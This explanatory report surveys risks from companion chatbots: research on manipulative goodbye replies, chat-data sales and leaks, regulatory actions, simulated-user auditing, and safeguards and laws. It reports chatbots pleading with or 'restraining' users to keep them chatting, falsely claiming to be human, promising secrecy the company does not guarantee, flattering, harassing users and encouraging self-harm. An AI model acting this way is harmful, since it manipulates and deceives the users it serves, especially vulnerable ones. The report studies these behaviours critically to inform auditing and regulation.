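| Restraint: the character grabs the user's arm | 13% | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure: the user hasn't given an answer | 20% | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
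| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 34% | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleading: the chatbot exists only for the user | 21% | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Another 3% of the manipulative replies ignored the goodbye, and some replies used more than one tactic.

All five tactics kept people in the chat for longer. The researchers report that manipulation increased engagement "up to 14×", which refers to the number of messages. The multiple is so large partly because people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost none. The most effective tactic added about 80 seconds to the chat, which is little for one conversation but could add up for someone who says goodbye several times a day.

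People seemed to stay for reasons other than enjoyment. The hook made them curious, while the other tactics often made them angry enough to argue. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had answered a manipulative reply. About three-quarters of these participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it, as if leaving might hurt the chatbot's feelings.

Participants had only one session, and they said goodbye because the instructions told them to, so some may have been happy to continue. In another experiment with 1,160 Americans, the hook worked equally well after 5 minutes of chat and after 15, so it doesn't require a bond. But none of the experiments can show whether people learn to ignore such replies over months, or whether someone who is already attached finds pleading harder to resist.

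Manipulation can also drive customers away. Pleading and restraint made people much more likely to say they would quit the app and warn others about it. Asked on a 100-point scale whether the company deserved to be sued, people gave an average rating of 37 after restraint and 17 after a neutral goodbye. One participant wrote on Reddit that the chatbot was like an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide if he left her.

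The hook, by contrast, kept people longest but did no measurable damage to the company's reputation. Companies that respond only to complaints may therefore drop the pleading and keep the hook. However, these answers were about an imaginary app, and people attached to a real companion may be slower to leave than they predict.

### What users disclose and what companies may do with it

According to Bradbury's *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale* (2026), Character.AI's chat histories include romantic conversations, medical histories, family problems and suicidal thoughts. De Freitas and colleagues cite research in which people disclosed more to chatbots that seemed human, so people may tell a companion more than they would type into a search engine. In November 2026, Phillips asked Character.AI characters whether they were human, and some said they were (*The Ticker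 Tape*).

Some characters also promise secrecy that the company doesn't guarantee. Jones (2026) recounts in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that a character posing as a therapist told testers from two consumer groups that anything they shared would stay "just between you and me". The Justice Department filing quotes a similar promise, but calls the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" and notes that the policy appears to let the company sell at least some users' chats. A language model can produce a promise of confidentiality because a therapist in a story would make one, and users can't easily tell that it guarantees nothing.

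In November 2026, the bankrupt company Character.AI proposed to sell its platform for $10 million, along with chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The sale would also have included location data and the risk scores it had given some users. The agreement did not require the buyer to keep existing privacy protections or limit how it could use or resell the data, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*.

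Forty-two attorneys general objected when a bankrupt chatbot startup tried to sell user data, including children's data. The court ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of the data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The company also asked to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made it name the investment firm, Octave Advisors, according to Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026).

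The same bidder won the auction with an offer of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. Adults' chats would move to the new owner so that those users could keep using their accounts, and the deal excludes under-18s' accounts. That exclusion may not protect a 15-year-old who registered as an adult. The court had scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December 2026, so the transfer was still a proposal at the start of that month.

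### Leaks of intimate conversations

Leaks have already exposed many users' conversations. In August 2025, researchers at the security publication Cybernews found a server that anyone could read without a password. It belonged to two companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat. Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* (2025) reports that the server exposed more than 600,000 images and videos, and millions of messages from over 400,000 users. Daily Security Review's *AI Companion Apps Expose Millions of Intimate Messages after Unprotected Kafka Instances* reports that the server stayed open for three weeks after the discovery, and that search engines for internet-connected devices had already listed it.

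A leak from MyLovely.AI, an "AI girlfriend" app, affected fewer people but may have done more damage to each. In April 2026 someone posted its database on a dark web forum, including email addresses, explicit images and the exact sexual requests users had typed. Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes 70,000 prompts linked to individual users* (2026) puts the number of people affected at 106,362. A blackmailer could use the email addresses to contact them. Investigators of the Chattee leak also warned of harassment and sexual blackmail, but their warning isn't evidence that either has happened.

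General-purpose chatbot apps also leak secrets. Chat & Ask AI, which gives access to assistants such as ChatGPT, exposed 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026). Some were requests for help with suicide, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*. This was the largest of the three leaks, and a privacy rule limited to companion apps would not have covered it.

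### Italy's case against Replika

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, stopped Replika from processing Italian users' data in February 2023. It reaffirmed the ban in April 2025, according to IAPP's *Italy's DPA reaffirms ban on Replika over AI and children's privacy concerns*. In May 2025 it announced a €5 million fine on Replika's maker, Luka, in *AI* (2025).

The authority applied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, for everything it does with personal data. datepersonale.md's *Administrative fine of 5 million euros* lists the main findings:

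- Until 2 February 2023, Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing Replika users' data.
- Its privacy policy broke the rules in several respects.
- Until the same date it had no age checks, although it said that minors were not allowed to use the app.
- The age checks it added later still had flaws.

The authority also ordered Luka to comply with the law and opened a separate investigation into how the company trains Replika's model. The decision is strong evidence that Luka handled data unlawfully, but the authority did not find that Replika had made anyone lonely, dependent or ill.

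Luka's case may not be over, because the authority's announcement mentions a pending appeal and no ruling on it is known. In March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the same authority's €15 million fine against OpenAI, almost entirely on a procedural point, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*. That ruling didn't concern Replika, and Luka's appeal may depend on different issues.

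### What users spend

According to PYMNTS, companion apps took in $150 million through mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as in the same quarter of 2023. Most users probably pay nothing. If all of Character.AI's monthly revenue had come from $9.99 subscriptions, about 530,000 people, or 4% to 5% of its monthly users, would have been paying. Some of the revenue came from advertising, so the true share may be lower.

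Purchase records in the Chattee and GiMe leak showed that some users had spent thousands of dollars on their virtual partners, according to BetaNews' *AI girlfriend apps leaked millions of intimate conversations and images*. *Major Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Information* puts the highest total at $18,000. The published figures don't show how many users spent thousands or whether they could afford it.

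People spend thousands of dollars on hobbies they enjoy, so high spending alone does not show that a chatbot exploits its users. To judge that, a regulator would need to know whether users regretted their purchases and what the chatbot had written just before they paid. Companies hold the payment records and chat logs, so they could check whether purchases tend to follow messages in which the chatbot pleads or acts jealous.

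### Covert selling by a trusted companion

A company could go further and have a companion recommend products without revealing that an advertiser had paid. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai already show adverts, but a user can recognise an ordinary advert. A companion's recommendation would look like a friend's advice, and the companion could time it using stored information about the user. It might suggest a particular sleeping pill to someone who had complained of insomnia the night before.

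Trials give only indirect evidence of how well paid recommendations from chatbots would work. Hidden political arguments barely changed people's views in the trial by Velez and colleagues, partly because politics rarely came up. Shopping may come up more often, since people ask chatbots what to buy, cook or watch. Luettgau and colleagues found that most people said they had followed a chatbot's advice, but nobody was paying that chatbot's maker to recommend anything.

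Covert selling would be hard to spot, because a single paid recommendation can look like an honest one. Investigators would have to ask the same question many times, through accounts with different histories, and check whether one brand came up more often than its quality or popularity would explain. That brand might still come up often because it is common in the model's training data, so they would also need to see the chatbot company's advertising contracts.

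## Testing a companion chatbot and choosing safeguards

An assessor has to talk to a chatbot and read what it writes to other people to find out whether it sells covertly, pleads with users or reinforces their delusions, because the company's policies won't show this. The assessor would naturally start by listing the users, then test the chatbot with simulated ones, read real conversations, follow users after release, choose safeguards, and check that they work. The main simulated test below covers general assistants, while the list of harmful behaviours comes from the companion app Replika.

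### Listing the uses and users

The list should include both the uses the company markets the product for and the other ways people use it. For each use, the assessor notes who might be harmed, what the chatbot would have to write to harm them, and which feature makes that more likely.

Suppose a company plans to add memory to a general assistant and designs a test for each of the following risks. A widower who chats every evening may see less of his friends as the chatbot learns more about him. A woman entering a manic episode may talk to the chatbot at four in the morning and have it praise again the business plan she discussed the day before. A 14-year-old who registered as 19 will be treated as an adult.

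The assessor should also decide before testing which failures would stop the release. A team that sets the threshold after seeing the results can easily choose one that the product passes.

### Testing with simulated users

SIM-VAIL, a framework that appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, tests how chatbots treat people with mental health problems. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, used one language model to play the user and another to score the replies of the chatbot under test. Each test had four steps:

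1. The researchers gave the simulated user one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. They also gave it one of six aims, such as getting agreement with a belief, permission for something risky, or closeness to the chatbot.
2. The simulated user planned messages that fitted this profile and seemed likely to provoke a bad reply. It could not ask directly for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime.
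3. The conversation ended when the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed, or after ten exchanges.
4. The scoring model rated the replies from 1 to 10 on 13 measures, including encouragement of dependence, poor responses to self-harm, and concerning behaviour overall.

The researchers ran each of 30 profiles three times on each of nine models, producing 810 conversations. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 3 and 4, and Llama 3.1 70B. Companies have since released newer models, so the scores apply to an earlier generation.

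Concerning behaviour was widespread, worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania and mildest with those who had OCD. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score (1.02), followed by GPT-5 (3.02), and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Simulated users without a vulnerability received safer replies.

A model can have serious weaknesses that its average score doesn't show. Several models, including GPT-5, responded well to some profiles and badly to others. Weilnhammer and colleagues argue that replies that help most people can make a particular person's problem worse. For example, reassurance may calm a nervous traveller, but someone with OCD may soon need it again, and each answer can strengthen the habit of asking.

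The researchers also tested whether one better reply could change a conversation. They replaced the first reply that scored 7 or more on the ten-point scale with a calmer one, then let the conversation continue. The chatbot's replies were less concerning over the next five exchanges. The improvement was modest, about 0.4 points if the published coefficient uses the same scale, but it supports intervening early.

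### How simulated tests can mislead

Because SIM-VAIL is designed to provoke failures, its results don't show how often they occur in ordinary use, as the University of Oxford warns. The risk in ordinary conversations could be lower, since most users aren't trying to make the chatbot fail, so the results may not be the "risk floor", or minimum level of risk, that Weilnhammer and colleagues describe. The risk could also be higher, because real conversations can last for months and companion apps add personas and memory. SIM-VAIL tested the models through developers' interfaces, without these features.

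Ten exchanges are too few to show whether a chatbot becomes possessive in its second month. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, the people who donated their Character.AI and Replika chats averaged 439 turns each, although half had 47 or fewer. SIM-VAIL scores rose as conversations went on, but the test's design probably explains part of the rise. The simulated user pushed for a failure and stopped once it got one, so the worst reply often came last. A better test of long chats would send the same crisis message at the start, after 50 exchanges and after 300, with memory switched on, and compare the replies.

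Scores from an AI judge also need checking. When 27 clinicians rated a sample of SIM-VAIL replies, their ratings correlated at 0.49 with the AI judge's and at only 0.41 with each other's. The judge was therefore about as reliable as a single clinician, but that is a low standard given how much the clinicians disagreed. The comparison also doesn't show whether a high score predicts harm to a patient.

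An AI judge might score models from its own maker too favourably. In the main test, Anthropic's models played the user and scored the replies, and Anthropic's Claude ranked best. A judge from OpenAI scored the conversations similarly, with a correlation of 0.91 on the main measure of risk, so this bias probably doesn't explain the ranking. But when OpenAI's GPT-5 both played the user and scored the replies, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 1.02 to 1.90. So small differences between products may depend on which model runs the test.

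Simulated users can also seem more realistic than they are. The clinicians rated 80% of the exchanges as broadly plausible or genuine. But a frightened person may change the subject, misread a reply or leave, while a simulated user keeps pursuing its aim. A simulated user has no health that could improve or worsen, so the test measures only what the chatbot writes.

A chatbot can reply differently each time it is given the same test, so passing once is weak evidence that it is safe. Even if it handles the same crisis safely 300 times in a row, its failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

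### Reading real conversations

Real conversations can reveal problems that testers didn't think to look for. For *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024), Zhang, Li and colleagues collected 35,390 excerpts of Replika chats that 10,149 users had posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. They classified 29.3% of the excerpts as containing harmful behaviour by the chatbot and sorted that behaviour into six categories covering 13 behaviours.

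| Category | Share of harmful excerpts | Behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Sexual misconduct, antisocial acts, physical aggression |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Disregard, control, manipulation, infidelity |
| False information | 18.7% | False claims about the world or about itself |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Insults, biased opinions |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Encouraging or trivialising either |
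| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Spying on people, or implying it |

The second category is the most distinctive. For example, one user told Replika that their daughter had been bullied, and it replied by remarking that it was Monday. A test that checks only for dangerous instructions would pass this reply, even though it hurt a user who wanted comfort.

Zhang and colleagues also describe four roles a chatbot can play in harmful behaviour. A perpetrator starts the behaviour and takes part in it, while an instigator nudges the user towards it. A facilitator joins in something the user started, and an enabler encourages it. Knowing the role helps a company choose a fix. If the chatbot makes unwanted sexual advances, the company needs to change what the chatbot initiates, whereas approving of a user's plan to hit his brother is a problem with how it responds.

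The 29.3% describes chats that users chose to post, so it is not the rate of harm in ordinary Replika conversations. Some users had also provoked the chatbot, for instance by giving it virtual weapons to see what it would do. GPT-4o, which classified most of the excerpts, may also have flagged too many. Human coders found harmful behaviour in 454 of 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts (22.7%), while GPT-4o flagged about 29.7% of the rest, if the published total includes those 454. If GPT-4o had flagged excerpts at the human coders' rate, about 2,300 fewer would count as harmful.

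A company can avoid the first problem by sampling its own logs at random, with privacy protections. It should sample users rather than messages, so that a few very heavy users don't dominate the sample, and then examine heavy users separately. Software can help review the large number of conversations. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, openly available models satisfactorily detected 12 of 14 signs of overreliance in at least one set-up. The researchers ran these models on their own systems, which kept intimate chats away from outside AI companies. People still need to check some of the conversations the software passes, as well as those it flags, to learn what it misses.

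### Watching outcomes after release

Chat logs don't show whether a user has stopped seeing friends or sleeping properly, so a company can ask a random sample of users about this when they join and again after one, three and twelve months. It should include people who have quit, since some may have left because the chatbot harmed them. It should also ask whether users still enjoy the conversations and whether they have tried to cut down, because frequent use could mean either enjoyment or dependence.

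If the company gives a new feature to a random group of users first, it can compare their answers with everyone else's. It also needs a way for families and clinicians to report serious incidents, because a single report may reveal a failure that no test covered.

### Choosing safeguards

Researchers have tested few safeguards on people who are attached to a companion app, so most of the evidence is indirect.

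**Reminders that the chatbot is not human** may help someone who believes it is a person or has feelings. But many attached users already know they are talking to software. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted advice less when it was labelled as AI-written, but the label did not reduce the advice's influence on them. In another experiment, children felt less close to a chatbot that made clear it was not human, but that version also used less friendly language, so the reminder may not be the reason. A reminder that interrupts a painful confession could feel like a rejection, and users may learn to ignore one that appears constantly.

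**Session breaks** give people a chance to stop and do something else, but no known trial shows that they make companion users less dependent or less lonely. California's SB 243 requires a break reminder at least every three hours for known minors. Character.AI users spent an average of about two hours a day on the app, so many would never see a reminder. A strict limit would reach more people, but it could cut someone off in a crisis or send them to a competitor's chatbot. The least risky first step is to stop chatbots from pleading when users say goodbye, since De Freitas and colleagues showed that such replies keep people in the chat.

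**Crisis referral** directs a person at risk to a helpline or other help. The reasoning for it is strong, but there is little evidence on whether users follow the referral or what happens to them afterwards. A referral is also not enough if the chatbot's other replies make the crisis worse, as Adam Raine's parents allege happened to their son.

False alarms matter more when the response is drastic. Suppose 1,500 of a million users show suicidal intent in a given week, the rate OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT. If software detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it produces 1,350 correct alerts and 9,985 false ones, so only about one alert in eight is correct. Showing a helpline number to everyone flagged does little harm. Contacting parents could discourage teenagers from confiding in anyone, or endanger a child whose parent is violent. A company can therefore offer help on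 weak evidence but should require stronger evidence before it tells a third party.

**A less relationship-seeking style** is the safeguard with the best trial evidence. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment peaked with a moderately warm chatbot, so removing only extreme affection may not reduce it. Users may like a cooler chatbot less and switch to another product, and a sudden change can distress people who are already attached. Companies should reduce flattery separately, because a chatbot can be friendly and still disagree with users.

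**Age checks** let a company give children stronger protection without applying the same limits to adults. Asking for a birth date is weak protection because a child can lie. Checks based on identity documents or facial analysis are harder to evade, but they collect sensitive data and may wrongly block adults. Checks built into a phone or computer can spare users from proving their age to every app, but a child who borrows an adult's device may still pass. There is no good evidence yet on how much any of these methods reduces harm from companion chatbots.

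**Limits on romantic role-play** are meant to reduce sexual misconduct by the chatbot, which made up 16.3% of the harmful excerpts that Zhang and colleagues identified, second only to false information. It included advances that users had explicitly refused and sexual conversations with minors. A company can block erotic role-play for minors, leave it off by default for adults, and make the chatbot stop as soon as a user refuses. Character.AI went further by ending open-ended chat for minors, but nobody has measured how that affected them. Many users grieved when Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, so a company that withdraws the feature from existing users should give them notice and support.

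### Checking that a safeguard works

To find out whether a break reminder helps, a company can randomly assign some users to get it and others not to, then compare their sleep, loneliness and attempts to cut down three months later. Counting how many users saw the reminder doesn't show whether it helped. The company should also ask users about their use of other chatbots, because someone who halves their time on one app may have moved to another. Withholding crisis referrals would be unethical, so the company could compare two forms of referral, such as a phone number and a button that connects the user directly.

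The company needs to repeat its tests after each major change to the model, since the change may stop a safeguard from working. An outside auditor should run some tests that the company hasn't seen, because developers can tune a model to pass tests they have seen.

### What the law requires

By early December 2026, the main legal measures stood as follows.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| New York's 2025 law on AI companions | In force |
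| California's SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California's SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July |
| New York's law on unsafe features for minors | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Hawaii's law | In force |
| Laws in nine other US states | Passed; take effect in 2027 |
| US federal bills | None known to have become law |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Opened in September 2025; no published findings known |
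| European Union's AI Act | Ban on harmful manipulation since February 2025; chatbot disclosure since August 2026 |
| China's rules on humanlike AI | Draft published in December 2025 |

SB 243 applies to any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so it probably covers some general assistants as well as companion apps. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. They must also have a published protocol for conversations about suicide. For users they know are minors, they must add break reminders and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. That number will be hard to interpret because it could rise if more users are in distress or if the software gets better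 at detecting distress.

Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, goes much further for minors. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that operators must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone. Apps will use an age bracket that the phone or computer supplies. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets these default limits for minors, which only a parent can change:

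- one hour per session and two hours a day
- no notifications
- no memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and 17

Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have feelings, flattering the child excessively or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. They must assess the risks of a new or substantially changed chatbot before releasing it, and they must submit to independent audits. If a threat of suicide or self-harm is credible and imminent, they must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a helpline. Children who suffer actual harm from a violation can sue.

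An operator that keeps minors out avoids most of these duties, so some companies may exclude teenagers rather than make their products safer for them. According to a California State Assembly analysis, trade associations called an earlier version of the bill too burdensome, and one group argued that it would cost startups disproportionately. The timing also appears to leave a gap, because SB 243's special rules for minors end when Adam's Law takes effect in January, but most of their replacements don't start until July.

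New York's new law bans 12 chatbot features for minors. The banned features in *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) include suggestions that the chatbot is human or has a personal relationship with the user, personal opinions, flattery, unprompted questions about feelings, and sexually explicit content. Operators must use reliable age checks before offering these features to anyone, and face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes a policy analyst who warns that several categories are broad or undefined. For example, it is unclear when praise for a child's homework becomes flattery.

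New York bars a chatbot from using anything a minor said about their health or personal life more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. Read literally, this would stop it from responding more carefully to a teenager who said yesterday that they were suicidal. California also limits memory, but it exempts information needed to keep the child safe.

Other states have passed narrower laws. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all 12 states with such laws require disclosure that the chatbot is AI and a protocol for suicidal users. Oregon also requires operators to use clinical expertise in deciding how to respond to users who remain suicidal after a referral. Companies may challenge some state laws on free-speech grounds, but JCOTS considers it too early to tell.

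The GUARD Act, a federal bill, would ban minors from using AI companions. Another federal bill, the KIDS Act, which had passed the House by August 2026, would require crisis resources and break reminders for minors. As part of an inquiry, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. Such an inquiry gathers information and does not establish that a company broke the law.

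The EU has no law specifically for companion chatbots. Its AI Act bans manipulative systems that cause or are likely to cause significant harm, including those that exploit a person's age or disability. Since August 2026, chatbot providers must also make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. EU privacy law applies too, and Italy used it to fine Replika's maker. In November 2025, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents consent.

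China's draft rules would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a human to take over when a user threatens suicide, and a guardian's consent before minors use AI for emotional companionship. A company that operates in China should check how the regulator has revised or implemented the draft.

### How far to protect adults

Most of the strictest rules protect minors. There is much more disagreement about how far companies should restrict adults. Linthicum describes a workshop that Stanford and Anthropic organised for people from AI companies, universities and advocacy groups. The resulting September 2026 report records disagreements over erotic role-play, emotional intimacy and paternalism.

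The participants disagreed about how far companies should restrict erotic role-play for adults. The documented cases of unwanted advances support strict controls on what a chatbot may initiate. They give less support for banning role-play that an adult has requested. Consent doesn't remove the risk of dependence, though, especially if the company profits from it.

The participants also disagreed about how much intimacy a companion should encourage. The report's general view is that companions should help people practise human relationships rather than replace them. That suits a shy student who wants to make friends, but it offers less to a housebound person with few chances to meet anyone. The loneliness trials don't resolve the disagreement, because they didn't focus on people who are isolated in this way.

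People disagree about when protecting adults becomes unjustified paternalism. A company can reasonably stop its chatbot from manipulating users or encouraging suicide, since few people would knowingly choose either. Limiting affection is harder to justify, because many users choose and value it. As a compromise, JCOTS suggests making chatbots less humanlike and less flattering by default and letting users turn on more intimate features. This preserves choice, but the people most prone to dependence may be the most likely to turn those features on.
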